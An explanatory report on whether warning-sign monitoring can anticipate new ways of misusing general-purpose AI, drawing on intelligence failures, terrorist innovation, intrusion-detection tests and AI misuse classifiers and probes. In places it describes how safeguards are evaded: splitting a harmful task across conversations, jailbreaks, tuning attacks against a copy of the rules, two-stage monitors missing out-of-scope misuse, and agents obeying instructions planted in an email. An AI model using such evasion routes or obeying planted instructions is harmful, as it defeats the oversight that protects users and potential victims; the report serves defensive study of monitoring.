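# Can monitoring for known warning signs anticipate new ways of misusing general-purpose AI?

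## What is an indicator, and when is a method of misuse new?

Misuse monitoring means watching for signs that someone is about to use an AI system to cause harm, or has already begun to. Developers screen requests to their models. Governments test models and collect incident reports, while banks, hospitals and other likely targets watch their own networks and customers. Nearly all of them work from lists of warning signs, drawn mostly from harm that someone has already seen or imagined. For example, *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind and its sister unit Jigsaw, lists misuse tactics drawn from the research literature and about 200 reported incidents from January 2023 to March 2024. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether such a list can warn of a method that nobody has tried. Part of the disagreement comes from loosely used terms,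 so this section defines them.

### The system and its misuse

A general-purpose AI system can do many kinds of task, including some that its developer did not plan for. A chatbot that translates, drafts letters and writes software is general-purpose, unlike a program that only reads number plates. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that when developers release such a system into open-ended settings, they typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use it.

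The definitions in the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) separate the model from the system around it. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, give the example of ChatGPT, a system that joins a language model to a filter that checks content. The separation matters for monitoring because someone who obtains only the model can run it on their own hardware without the filter.

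Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as when a fraudster has a system imitate a victim's grandson. A patient who gets a wrong dosage from a chatbot has not misused it, because the patient meant no harm. The AI Act's related term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", covers any use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, whether or not it is malicious. The term excludes methods that nobody could reasonably foresee, which are especially hard to anticipate through monitoring.

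### Indicators and signatures

An indicator is an observable sign that someone chose in advance because they expect it to precede or accompany a harmful act. To detect telephone fraud, for example, a bank might watch for a customer who asks to send a large sum that same day to an account she has never paid before. Such a request doesn't prove fraud, since she may be buying a car.

Security teams use "indicator" in more than one sense. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *indicator* covers signs that an attack is imminent, that it is under way, or that a compromise may already have happened. NIST's guidance on handling incidents is stricter. According to a summary by the security company Rapid7 (2017), it uses "precursor" for signs of a future incident and "indicator" for signs of a present or past one. Rapid7 adds that response teams rarely have precursors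 to work with and usually first see an incident already in progress. A team that "monitors indicators" may therefore be promising only to notice an incident quickly once it has begun.

In *A Framework for Cyber Indications and Warning* (2018), published by INSA, a US association for intelligence and national security, analysts derive indicators by anticipating a scenario and breaking it down into pieces they can watch for. Each indicator therefore comes from a scenario that someone has already imagined. But different scenarios can share indicators. Many kinds of fraud, for example, involve an urgent transfer to an unfamiliar account. Much of the hope of catching new methods with old indicators depends on this kind of overlap.

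A signature is the most precise kind of indicator. It matches the traces of one known attack or family of attacks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, defines an attack signature in its *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020) as a specific sequence of events that points to an attempt at unauthorised access. In telephone fraud, the script that one gang reads to every victim would be a signature. An attacker's habits can also serve as one. Paine, writing for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, notes that aspects of an attacker's methods can work like a fingerprint if they are distinct enough.

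*Cybersecurity data science*, an overview of machine learning in cybersecurity, describes signatures as the simplest effective way to detect known attacks, but ineffective against unknown ones. It describes anomaly detection, which flags departures from normal activity without any description of an attack, as effective against unforeseen attacks. It adds that an anomaly is not always an intrusion, so false alarms may rise.

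### How to measure a warning

Suppose a bank runs a monitor over 1,000 transfers, of which 10 are fraudulent. The monitor flags 8 of the fraudulent transfers, so its detection rate, the share of harmful cases it flags, is 80%. It also flags 99 of the 990 honest transfers, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 10%. Neither rate alone is enough to judge the monitor, and when misuse is rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most of the cases flagged for staff are false alarms.

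A detection rate also describes only the cases it was measured on. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which tools for detecting deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video that pass for real) did about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the collections researchers usually use to test them. If the bank's 10 frauds all followed known methods, the 80% detection rate is no evidence about frauds that use a new method.

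Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. A warning that arrives after the attack gives no lead time, and INSA calls it "news". If the bank's monitor flags a transfer at noon and the money would leave at four, the lead time is four hours. Whether that is enough depends on how fast the bank acts. In an INSA survey of security executives and practitioners, more than a fifth did not know how long their organisation took to respond after it received a warning.

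### Where an observer can look

Indicators can sit in the model, in its use, or in the world outside.

Signs in the model itself concern what it can do. If testers find before release that a model can imitate a voice from a short recording, they know that impersonation may become easier, possibly months before any fraudster has access. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But signs this early are vague, because they identify an ability without showing who will use it, against whom or by what method. Testers also find only the abilities that they think to test for or happen to notice.

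The use of a model provides more specific indicators, found in the requests people make, the answers they receive, and the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Misuse classifiers, which are models that score how likely a request or an answer is to be misuse, screen much of this material. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview from the time of GPT-4, describes a simple indicator of behaviour: a user whose requests a filter repeatedly blocks. The developer can then warn the user, restrict their access or ban them. Such signs can help show a user's intent, which a test of the model cannot reveal. Their lead time varies enormously. The developer has a week to respond if a fraudster spends that long refining scripts with a chatbot, but only minutes if the fraudster clones a voice and makes the call immediately.

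Use can also go unobserved. Clifford notes that once anyone can download a model, nobody can reliably oversee how people modify or use it. Even on a developer's own service, users can split a harmful task into innocuous parts and request each in a separate conversation, which Bengio and colleagues list as a known way around safeguards. A monitor that checks one conversation at a time may then flag nothing.

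Warning signs from outside AI companies come from criminal forums, incident databases, police files and victims. Bengio and colleagues describe underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools for cyberattacks, and a tool can be advertised there before it harms anyone. In INSA's survey, 42% of respondents drew warnings from the dark web, the hidden part of the internet where some of this trade takes place. Outside signs can expose misuse that no AI company could have seen, including misuse of downloaded models. But most come late, and some never come, because people and institutions often hesitate to report AI-driven fraud out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. A victim's report comes too late to warn that victim, but it gives the next one perhaps several weeks' warning.

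### Four grades of novelty

A method is novel if it is missing from the lists and examples used to make the indicators. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) sets a stricter test, counting only attacks that were infeasible or impossible without AI. It excludes AI-written phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) because human criminals can already write them. This test is sensible for measuring how much AI adds to an attacker's powers, but it is too coarse for monitoring, because a change that adds nothing to those powers can still defeat a signature. A scale with four grades suits monitoring better, and one fraud can illustrate all four.

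In one well-documented fraud, a caller uses an AI clone of a relative's voice, claims to be in trouble and asks for money.

In a variant of a known technique, the fraudster makes the same call in another language, with another pretext, or with a newer voice tool that leaves different traces in the audio. A signature based on the old tool's traces may miss a call made with the new one. The bank's indicator, a large and urgent payment to a new account, still works. Variants require no inventiveness, so a monitor that misses them is unlikely to catch less familiar methods.

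**A new combination of known techniques.** Now the fraudster has an AI system compile a profile of the family from public posts, write a few friendly messages in the relative's name, place the call, and follow it with a faked video. Software around the model runs these steps in order, which is known as orchestration. The lists include every step but not the sequence. Single indicators may still fire, but each is weak, and if the fraudster spreads the steps over several services, each company sees only part of the sequence. As a parallel in ordinary cybercrime, INSA points to three large ransomware outbreaks of 2017, WannaCry, NotPetya and BadRabbit, which all drew on one published collection of attack tools. It remarks that attackers can use such tools in new ways that are difficult to anticipate.

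With **a new technique for a known harm**, the victim loses money as before, but through a method that isn't on the list. For example, a fraudster might deceive an AI agent that pays a household's bills, without ever speaking to a person. Indicators based on conversation, such as a familiar voice, pressure or a plea for secrecy, would miss this fraud. An indicator tied to the harm itself can still detect it, because money still moves to an unfamiliar account. A security team that already monitors agents would grade the same fraud as only a variant, because the grade depends on which list the method is compared with.

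A method of misuse can be new because it causes a new kind of harm. For example, a group might place thousands of calls in cloned voices and ask for nothing, aiming only to make people in one region stop believing genuine calls from their bank or hospital. No money moves, so nobody has a loss to report. A fraud team would have no entry for this in its list of indicators and may not even regard it as its business. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of work at Microsoft, makes a similar point about safety benchmarks, which measure notions of harm that already exist and so cannot be relied on when a new ability brings a harm that people do not yet fully understand.

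This last grade has the least certain border of the four. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) says that no systematic or agreed list of harms exists, and proposes one with stable upper levels and room for additions below. If a list had a heading as broad as "loss of trust", the group's campaign would count as a new technique for a known harm, but such a broad heading would give a monitor very little to look for.

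### Anticipating, detecting, recognising

A claim that monitoring "caught" a new method can mean three different things. Anticipating a method means describing it before anyone uses it, in enough detail that a monitor could look for it. Detecting its first use means flagging that case while it happens, or at least before the damage is complete. Recognizing it means working out afterwards that the case was misuse and that the method was new, then adding it to the list of known methods.

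A monitor can detect a method it did not anticipate, because detection requires less knowledge. It takes only one trace that matches an existing indicator or stands out from normal activity. For example, a bank that has not foreseen voice cloning may still hold every large first-time transfer for a day. When a cloned voice first deceives a customer into sending her savings, the hold stops the transfer. The clerk records a "suspected scam" but learns nothing about the voice. The bank has detected the first use of the method without anticipating or recognising it.

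Computer security faces the same situation with zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's provider does not know about and so cannot write signatures for. But an intruder who enters through such a flaw still has to do something once inside, such as copying files in bulk, and that step may be well known.

People can also anticipate a method of misuse and still fail to detect it. The field now expects voice cloning, but in one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook the clone for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

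Recognizing a new method of misuse after its first use is too late for the first victim but helps protect later ones. The list that Marchal and colleagues compiled is largely this kind of recognition, since it sorts incidents after the fact. Clifford credits monitoring with revealing new patterns of misuse so that developers can improve their safeguards. Once a method is on the list, the monitor may flag it routinely, and in hindsight it can look as if the monitor had anticipated the method. A fair test of anticipation has to use the list as it stood the day before the method was first used.

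Signs in how people use an AI system could give an hour's warning of a variant of a known method but no warning of a new kind of harm. Whether monitoring can anticipate misuse therefore depends on how new the misuse is, where the indicators are observed, and how much lead time is needed.

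## What do older warning systems show about attacks not tried before?

Military intelligence, counterterrorism and network security had lists of warning signs long before anyone needed one for AI. People in these fields have often had to explain why an attack surprised them. Public health has the same problem with new diseases, so it built a second system alongside its lists.

### How analysts build an indicator list

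In about 1948, US intelligence agencies began to list what the Soviet Union might do before starting a war. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) describes the method that grew out of these lists. Cynthia Grabo, a US government analyst from 1942 to 1980, wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook, so most of her examples come from the Second World War and the Cold War.

Analysts first assume, for example, that a country is about to invade its neighbour. They then deduce what the country would have to do beforehand. Its army needs supplies, its units have to move or at least go on alert, and someone has to give the order to attack. The analysts turn each preparation into signs that an observer could see or overhear. "Mobilisation of manpower" is too vague to watch for, so they may split it into a dozen or more specific actions. Collectors in the field watch for these actions,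 and analysts at headquarters judge whether the reports indicate preparations for war.

The entries on a list of warning signs come from three kinds of knowledge. Some follow from logic or long precedent, such as the fact that every army must supply its troops before it fights. Others come from the country's military doctrine. The rest come from what the country did in a recent war or crisis, which Grabo values highly because theory can't replace observing real events. For example, after the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, US analysts refined their lists for the whole Soviet-led alliance.

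INSA applies the same logic to computer networks, in seven steps. An organisation identifies the assets it most needs to protect, narrows the possible attackers to the 10 or 15 that matter most, and writes at least two scenarios for each attacker, including the most likely and the most dangerous. It breaks the scenarios down into indicators and rehearses a response to each one. Then it assigns someone to collect information on every indicator and acts when they start to appear.

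New methods can be missed at any of the early steps. The team writes no scenario for an attacker ranked sixteenth, and it can't list indicators for a method that none of its members thinks of. INSA recognises part of the problem, warning teams not to plan only for what an adversary can already do. It also suggests that they role-play the attacker so that they don't assume the attacker thinks as they do.

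But INSA also advises teams to drop indicators that would probably appear in several scenarios, since these do not show which scenario is unfolding. This advice makes sense for identifying which listed attack is coming, but it is poor for anticipating an unlisted one because it discards shared indicators such as the urgent transfer to an unfamiliar account.

Grabo writes that every crisis brings developments that no list of warning signs anticipated, some of which may never happen again. Even a great national mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the listed actions, and collectors will observe fewer still. In her view, ticking off items on a list has never produced a warning. The timing of preparations also varies. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May, while the preparations for crushing the Hungarian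 revolt of 1956 took only a few days. Most agencies therefore stopped dividing their lists into early and late signs.

She put more trust in a chronology. The analyst records anything that might indicate hostile or merely abnormal activity, including rumours, by the date it happened, without first showing that the items are connected. An odd report therefore stays on record even if it matches nothing on the list. She reasoned that "while not all anomalies lead to crises, all crises are made up of anomalies". Automated anomaly detection rests on a similar idea.

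Grabo estimates that things are pretty normal about 95% of the time, so an analyst who reports every day that nothing unusual is happening will usually be right, even with no information. That analyst could miss every attack and still have a record that looks like evidence of good monitoring.

### When the list describes a different attack

In 1973, Israel was watching for a different kind of war from the one that came. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, explains that Israeli intelligence relied on an informal checklist known as "the Concept". According to the checklist, Egypt would not attack until it could strike from the air at long range and had enough Scud missiles to prevent an Israeli counterattack deep into Egypt. Egyptian doctrine, which followed the Soviet model, also called for any war to open with heavy bombing of the enemy's air power. The director of Israeli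 military intelligence therefore watched Egypt's airfields.

Egypt had concluded that it would lose too many aircraft in such a raid, and planned instead to send ground forces across the Suez Canal. This departure from doctrine was enough to make the checklist misleading, even though it required no new weapon.

A more general indicator, such as troops massing at the canal, would have fitted the new plan as well as the old one, but Egypt had undermined that too. It had held yearly exercises near the canal since the late 1960s, so Israeli analysts came to expect a surge of troops. About a week before the war, it called up four divisions of reservists, supposedly for the exercise, and then announced that it had released 20,000 of them. Israel had counted on 48 hours' notice to mobilise its own reserves. It issued a partial call-up on the morning of 6 October, the day the war began.

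The two kinds of indicator failed for different reasons. Activity at the airfields was specific to one method of attack, so it no longer gave warning when the method changed. Troops at the border were a more general sign and still appeared, but their presence had so many innocent explanations that Egypt could use one as cover. Monitoring AI for misuse involves a similar choice. A sign tied closely to one method is easy to interpret but also easy to avoid, while a sign common to many methods also appears in a great deal of harmless activity.

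Sometimes analysts read the available signs carefully, but the signs point to the wrong act. Before East Germany closed the border inside Berlin in August 1961, Western agencies expected it to do something about the flood of refugees. The evidence suggested that it would cut off access to Berlin from the rest of East Germany, a less drastic step that would not have violated the agreements on the city's status. Grabo often complains that people ignored good evidence, but she says she can hardly find any that they ignored in this case. The agencies failed to foresee that East Germany would close the border inside the city, even though they considered East Berlin their best source of information in the communist world.

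Lists of warning signs also take time to update. Grabo reports that US analysts needed ten months to accept that the first two North Vietnamese regiments had arrived in South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65. Once they accepted that North Vietnam was sending whole regiments, they rarely took more than two months to accept the next one. They were faster because they now had a category for the evidence, which was not necessarily better than before. In another case, a well-informed supervisor spent weeks resisting the conclusion that the Soviet Union was about to export arms to the Middle East, because it had never exported arms outside the communist world.

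### Signals, noise and the demand for certainty

Most scholars of surprise attacks agree that some evidence usually exists beforehand. They disagree about why it so rarely leads to action.

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the classic study of the 1941 Japanese attack on the US fleet, distinguishes signals, the pieces of information that point to the coming attack, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them. The signals were easy to pick out after the attack, when everyone knew what they pointed to, but beforehand each one had other plausible meanings. On this view, collecting more information does not solve the problem, because it also brings in more noise.

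Copple's details, several of them from Wohlstetter, fit this account. In late November 1941 the US Navy warned that Japan might move suddenly in any direction, but its analysts in Hawaii expected an assault on British Malaya. When the Japanese carriers stopped transmitting, a naval intelligence officer assumed they were still in home waters. About an hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor, radar operators on Oahu saw aircraft approaching, and the lieutenant on duty told them the planes were American bombers.

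American naval war games had opened with a carrier raid on Pearl Harbor, and in December 1940 the commandant of the naval forces in Hawaii warned that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike there. Planners had anticipated the attack in some detail, but the people on watch still did not detect it in time, so a longer list of imagined methods would not have helped them.

Grabo blames warning failures more on disbelief than on noise. She names five crises, from Korea in 1950 to the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, in which indications were available but too many people could not or would not believe them. She also notes, from social science research, that someone who has ruled out an event tends to dismiss evidence for it as irrelevant. This matters most for new methods, because a lack of precedent seems like a good reason to rule something out.

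Richard Betts was more pessimistic. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) he argued that intelligence failures are inevitable, because the evidence is ambiguous, decision-makers have fixed ideas and little time, and every reform has drawbacks. Always assuming the worst, for example, soon exhausts leaders with false alarms, and people learn to ignore an official sceptic appointed to challenge every judgement. Betts thought that reform could improve performance slightly but could not eliminate surprise, so governments also had to prepare for warning to fail.

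Copple's practical conclusion is close to his. She advises planners to stop making plans that depend on an unambiguous warning of war, and to act on ambiguous signs of an adversary's posture and readiness. She describes a planning meeting at which US officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what an unambiguous warning would look like and ended further apart than they began. Her recent example of the danger of depending on one is Hamas's attack of October 2023. Israeli intelligence had obtained the attack plan long before, but officials dismissed it as "totally imaginative".

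Acting on ambiguous signs has drawbacks, though. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, notes that Israeli leaders received warning in 1973 but hesitated to mobilise, partly because mobilisation would have hurt the economy and might have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. This explanation differs from the faulty checklist, but both may be true. Analysts may have watched for the wrong preparations while politicians had good reasons to wait for better evidence.

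Ikani objects to sorting warnings into just successes and failures, and instead grades them on a five-step scale from full success to complete failure. She gives separate grades for analysis (whether someone understood the threat in time), process (whether the warning reached the people who could act) and politics (whether they took it seriously). Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, US agencies described the coming invasion in detail and their own government believed them. She counts this as a success, although the invasion went ahead. France and Germany also received American warnings but remained unconvinced, partly because they remembered the false intelligence about Iraq two decades earlier.

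Her scale suits new methods of misuse. A monitor that detects one without recognising it would rank low for analysis, but it could still lead staff to suspend the account. The scale also explains why counting disasters is misleading. Successful warnings often look like false alarms afterwards, because someone acted and the disaster did not happen.

The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid that draws on more than two dozen surprises between 1939 and 2010, assumes that clear and timely reports before such events will remain the exception. Its recommendations include two exercises that do not rely on known attacks. In a premortem, analysts suppose that their current assessment is wrong and try to explain why. In "defensive casing", they look for weak points on their own side, as a burglar would look over a house. Both exercises depend on what the participants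 can imagine.

### What came before new forms of terrorism

Armies are large and their preparations are hard to hide. Terrorist groups are a closer comparison for AI misuse, since they are small, secretive and free to change their methods. In August 2010 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works to protect the United States from weapons of mass destruction, gathered specialists in California to ask whether anyone can predict terrorist innovation. *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect* (Rasmussen and Hafez, 2010) reports on the seven cases the specialists discussed.

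| Case | What was new | Signs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner hijackings by the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, 1968–70 | Hijacking, familiar from non-political cases in Latin America, became a way to draw world attention to a local conflict | Harsher rhetoric, too vague to reveal the method |
| Killing of the Spanish prime minister by the Basque group ETA, 1973 | First use of explosives by ETA, in a tunnel; an earlier prison escape had given it the idea | An intelligence report that hinted at an attack; careless behaviour by members living in Madrid |
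| Attempt by the IRA to kill the British prime minister, 1984 | A long-delay timer that let the bomber leave weeks ahead | Earlier attempts on prominent people |
| Nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | First use of a chemical warfare agent in a terrorist attack | At least 20 earlier chemical or biological attacks; neighbours' complaints; anonymous letters to police |
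| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | Disputed: the design of the bomb, or the way the far right adapted its ideology | Theft of explosives that police did not pursue |
| Al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001 | Hijacking combined with suicide attack | Public threats; earlier attacks on US targets abroad; hijackers already known as a threat |
| London transport bombings, 2005 | British citizens carried out suicide bombings in their own country | Two of the bombers had come up in earlier investigations |

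The participants agreed that terrorist innovation is usually gradual and combines older methods. Few of the seven cases involved a technique that nobody had used before. The clearest example of a new combination is the 2001 attacks, which combined hijacking with suicide attacks, both of which other groups had already used. Airport security at the time was designed for hijackers who would take hostages and negotiate, so it concentrated on weapons that would let them hold passengers for a long time. The 2001 hijackers did not need such weapons because they meant to crash the aircraft.

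Most terrorist groups innovated because a state had blocked their usual methods or because those methods had stopped achieving anything. Al-Qaeda, for example, turned to British recruits when tighter security after 2001 made it hard to send its own people abroad. Aum Shinrikyo was an exception, because its leader was fascinated by chemical weapons for their own sake. Adam Dolnik argued that ideology and leadership explained the group's choice of these weapons better than any calculation about security.

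The participants also found that nearly every case involved a leader who demanded new methods or was open to them, and an ideology that justified the violence. Several of the groups made decisions centrally but gave freedom to the people who carried them out. Rasmussen and Hafez add that the innovating organisation was large and wealthy in every case except ETA, but two other cases on their list also seem not to fit. Four men carried out the London bombings. The official account of the Oklahoma City bombing names one man and one accomplice, although both specialists on that case suspected that others had helped.

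The participants were pessimistic about prediction. They thought intelligence or police work could have given warning in five of the seven cases, but that the importance of some signs became clear only with hindsight. Terrorists can combine old methods in seemingly endless ways, so it is hard to say which combination will come next. The participants also concluded that no list of indicators is universal and that each has to fit the particular innovation a group is pursuing. Such a list is little help to anyone who does not yet know what that innovation is.

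Two signs did recur, however: a specific threat in a leader's statements and an earlier attempt by the same group to use an innovative method. Both are signs that a group is learning, and an observer can watch for them without knowing how the final attack will work.

Before the Tokyo attack, police who watched only for guns and explosives would have had no reason to worry about Aum Shinrikyo, but police who watched the group itself would have seen it recruit scientists, praise a nerve agent in its publications, trouble its neighbours with strange smells and carry out a series of mostly unsuccessful attacks. Dolnik concluded that vigilant security forces could easily have detected the preparations. Failed attempts are especially informative because they reveal both what a group wants and how far it has got.

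Watching for a group that is learning shows who is dangerous long before it shows what they will do or when. In 2001 US agencies knew that al-Qaeda wanted to attack the United States, but this knowledge did not lead them to expect aircraft to be used as missiles. The observer also has to know about the group already, keep watching it for months or years, and have the legal power to do so. The Japanese authorities were reluctant to interfere with a religious organisation.

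An AI developer can do something similar by looking at an account's activity over several weeks instead of judging each request alone. This can reveal someone who keeps trying, failing and adjusting, even if no single request matches a known method. But it works only if the person has to learn through attempts the developer can see. If an AI system supplies skills that a group would once have learned through trial and error, the group may make fewer of the mistakes that exposed Aum Shinrikyo.

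The workshop's seven detailed histories are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the organisers chose famous attacks that had been carried out and included no plots that failed early or that police foiled. As Rasmussen and Hafez acknowledge, the factors they found could be just as common among groups that never innovated. Thousands of angry organisations have ambitious leaders and issue threats. Without knowing how many of them go on to do something new, nobody can work out how often these signs would be false alarms.

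### A measured case: old signatures against unfamiliar attacks

Researchers who study histories of surprise mostly study the failures, so those histories cannot supply a detection rate. In network security, a tester can measure one by running hundreds of attacks against a detector and counting the alerts. Holm (2014) did this in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks* to check the common claim that signature-based detectors cannot catch attacks that are new to them.

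One study tested Snort, a program that compares network traffic with rules describing known attacks. It deliberately used an old official rule set and ran 356 severe attacks against it. The rules could in theory recognise 173 of these attacks, and the set had no rules for the other 183. Because the rule set was old, this comes close to a fair test of anticipation.

Snort detected 17% of the unknown attacks on average (about 31 of 183) and 54% of the known ones (about 93 of 173). So it did detect some unknown attacks, contrary to the common claim, but a known attack was about three times as likely to raise an alert. Snort also missed almost half of the attacks it had rules for.

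Signatures can catch attacks they were not written for because attackers reuse parts. One part of an attack exploits a software flaw, and another carries the code the attacker wants to run once inside. A signature for that code can catch later attacks that reuse it, even if they exploit a different flaw.

Some of these detections are less useful than they look. A rule may fire on an unfamiliar attack only because it is so broad that it also fires on ordinary traffic, or because of a detail the attacker could easily change. Holm examined how Snort had detected the unknown attacks, how prone the rules were to false alarms and how easily an attacker could evade them. He then conservatively estimated the detection rate at 8.2%, less than half the original figure.

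Even a low detection rate can be useful if an attacker has to take several steps. Suppose an intruder needs four unfamiliar attacks in a row, and each has an independent 17% chance of raising an alert. The chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.83⁴, or about 53%. At 8.2% per step, it is about 29%. But real steps are unlikely to be independent. An intruder who gets past the detector once has probably chosen tools that its rules don't cover, and will keep using them.

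Holm's experiment covers only part of the problem of novelty. He could use only attacks that someone had already invented, though they were new to Snort's rules. All of them were attacks on computers over a network, the only kind of harm Snort is designed to detect. The averages do not separate close variants of known attacks from truly unfamiliar ones, and the detection rate for unfamiliar attacks could be much lower. The test also did not include a live opponent, who could try an attack against a copy of the rules and adjust it until no alert appeared.

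The figures therefore should not be used to forecast how well monitoring will detect AI misuse. Misuse classifiers learn from examples and can respond to similarities that a fixed rule would miss, so their results on unfamiliar misuse need to be measured separately. The same method of testing still applies, which is to run an old list against later attacks and then check how many of the detections an attacker could easily have avoided.

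### Listed diseases and unusual reports

Public health agencies also work from lists, in a system called indicator-based surveillance. Doctors and laboratories report cases of listed diseases in a standard format, and epidemiologists compare the numbers with what they would expect for the place and season. This works well for measles or cholera, where everyone knows what to count. A new disease is not on the list, so its first patients may be recorded as having ordinary pneumonia or not recorded at all.

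For this reason, many agencies also run event-based surveillance. Staff collect reports of anything unusual, even if the report doesn't name a disease. Examples include a cluster of unexplained deaths, a call from a worried nurse, a rumour in a local newspaper or a sudden shortage of a medicine. Staff discard clearly irrelevant reports, verify the rest with local officials, and then assess the risk.

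International law made the same change. The International Health Regulations govern how countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization. Until the 2005 revision, countries had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The revised rules kept a list of diseases but added four questions for any other event: is its impact on public health serious, is it unusual or unexpected, is it likely to spread across borders, and is it likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the organisation, even if the cause is unknown.

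ProMED, an email service through which health workers share reports of outbreaks, has carried early informal reports of new diseases. In February 2003 it published a question about rumours of deaths in the Chinese city of Guangzhou, which turned out to concern SARS. On 30 December 2019 it published a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, the first widely noticed sign of Covid-19 outside China. Nobody had anticipated either disease, and people were already ill when the reports appeared, so they gave early warning only to places the disease had not yet reached.

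Event-based surveillance is labour-intensive because someone has to check the rumours, most of which are false alarms. An AI company that wanted an equivalent would need a way for banks, hospitals and victims to send it complaints that fit none of its categories of misuse, and staff who could investigate them.

Monitoring for AI misuse would also have to deal with fraudsters and attackers who adapt to what they think others are watching for. Epidemiologists mostly don't have this problem, because a virus doesn't change its symptoms in response to the reporting system.

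## How well do AI misuse classifiers recognise misuse they were not built for?

Unlike Snort, the rule-based detector in Holm's experiment, a misuse classifier can give a high score to a request that resembles its training examples without matching any of them. Developers hope that classifiers will therefore recognise methods nobody has tried. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 show that they often recognise a listed harm when it is disguised in a new way, but there is much less evidence about harms that nobody listed.

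### From a written policy to a blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, builds its classifiers. Anthropic starts with a policy, which it calls a constitution, that lists permitted and restricted kinds of content in ordinary language. In the policy on chemical weapons, for example, the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry, and the restricted list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. Without the permitted list, the classifier would block too many harmless questions.

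A language model then turns the policy into training examples by writing requests under every heading, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developer uses a model without safety training for this, because one with that training would often refuse. Other programs add variety by translating and paraphrasing the examples or applying known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. The developer also adds ordinary, harmless conversations.

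A second language model learns from these examples to score how likely a text is to be harmful. Anthropic's 2025 system used two such classifiers. One scored the user's request, and the other scored the answer as the main model generated it, updating the score with every word or part of a word. When a score passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. Other systems pass a suspicious case to a larger model or a human reviewer instead of blocking it.

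The threshold determines how cautious the system is. Anthropic's team made an early prototype so cautious that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic way for developers to choose the threshold. The method uses a sample of labelled conversations to find the most sensitive threshold that keeps false alarms below a chosen limit, such as 5%. The method's mathematical guarantee holds only if future conversations come from the same distribution as the sample. Developers can sample ordinary traffic, so they can fairly safely promise a limit on false alarms. They can't use the same calculation to promise a detection rate for attacks that don't exist yet, because they have no examples to sample.

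A well-chosen threshold also can't make up for inaccurate scores. In one of Schirmer and colleagues' tests, the scoring model had been trained on examples from the same collection as the test data, and the monitor caught nearly all harmful answers. In another, the scoring model was Llama Guard, a general safety classifier from Meta, applied to conversations it had not been trained for, and the monitor caught fewer than 80%. The two collections also differed in difficulty and format, so the unfamiliar conversations may explain only part of the gap.

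### Prompted models and activation probes

A developer can also skip the training and ask a general model whether a request is harmful. The developer can then change the policy just by changing the instructions. But running a second model of similar size on every request could double the developer's bill.

An activation probe requires far less computation. While a language model processes a request, it computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations. A probe is a small program, sometimes just a weighted sum, trained to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using these numbers. The main model computes them anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

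Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since deployed such probes in its Gemini models. The best probes made about as few errors as a prompted Gemini model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The team also tested a combination in which a probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

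Anthropic's newer system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), has a similar structure. A probe screens every exchange, and a trained classifier checks the roughly 5.5% that look suspicious. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

Two-stage systems can miss unfamiliar misuse, because if the lightweight probe gives a new method a low score, the more capable classifier never processes it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a version at OpenAI in which the first stage checks whether a conversation concerns a high-risk subject, such as biology. In that system, misuse outside the chosen subjects would not reach the second stage.

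### Where an unfamiliar method escapes

Sometimes the policy does not name the harm. A policy against fraud, for example, may not cover cloned-voice calls that ask for no money and only damage people's trust in genuine calls. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested two ready-made classifiers, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, on AI agents that obey instructions planted in an email, a harm for which neither classifier had a category.

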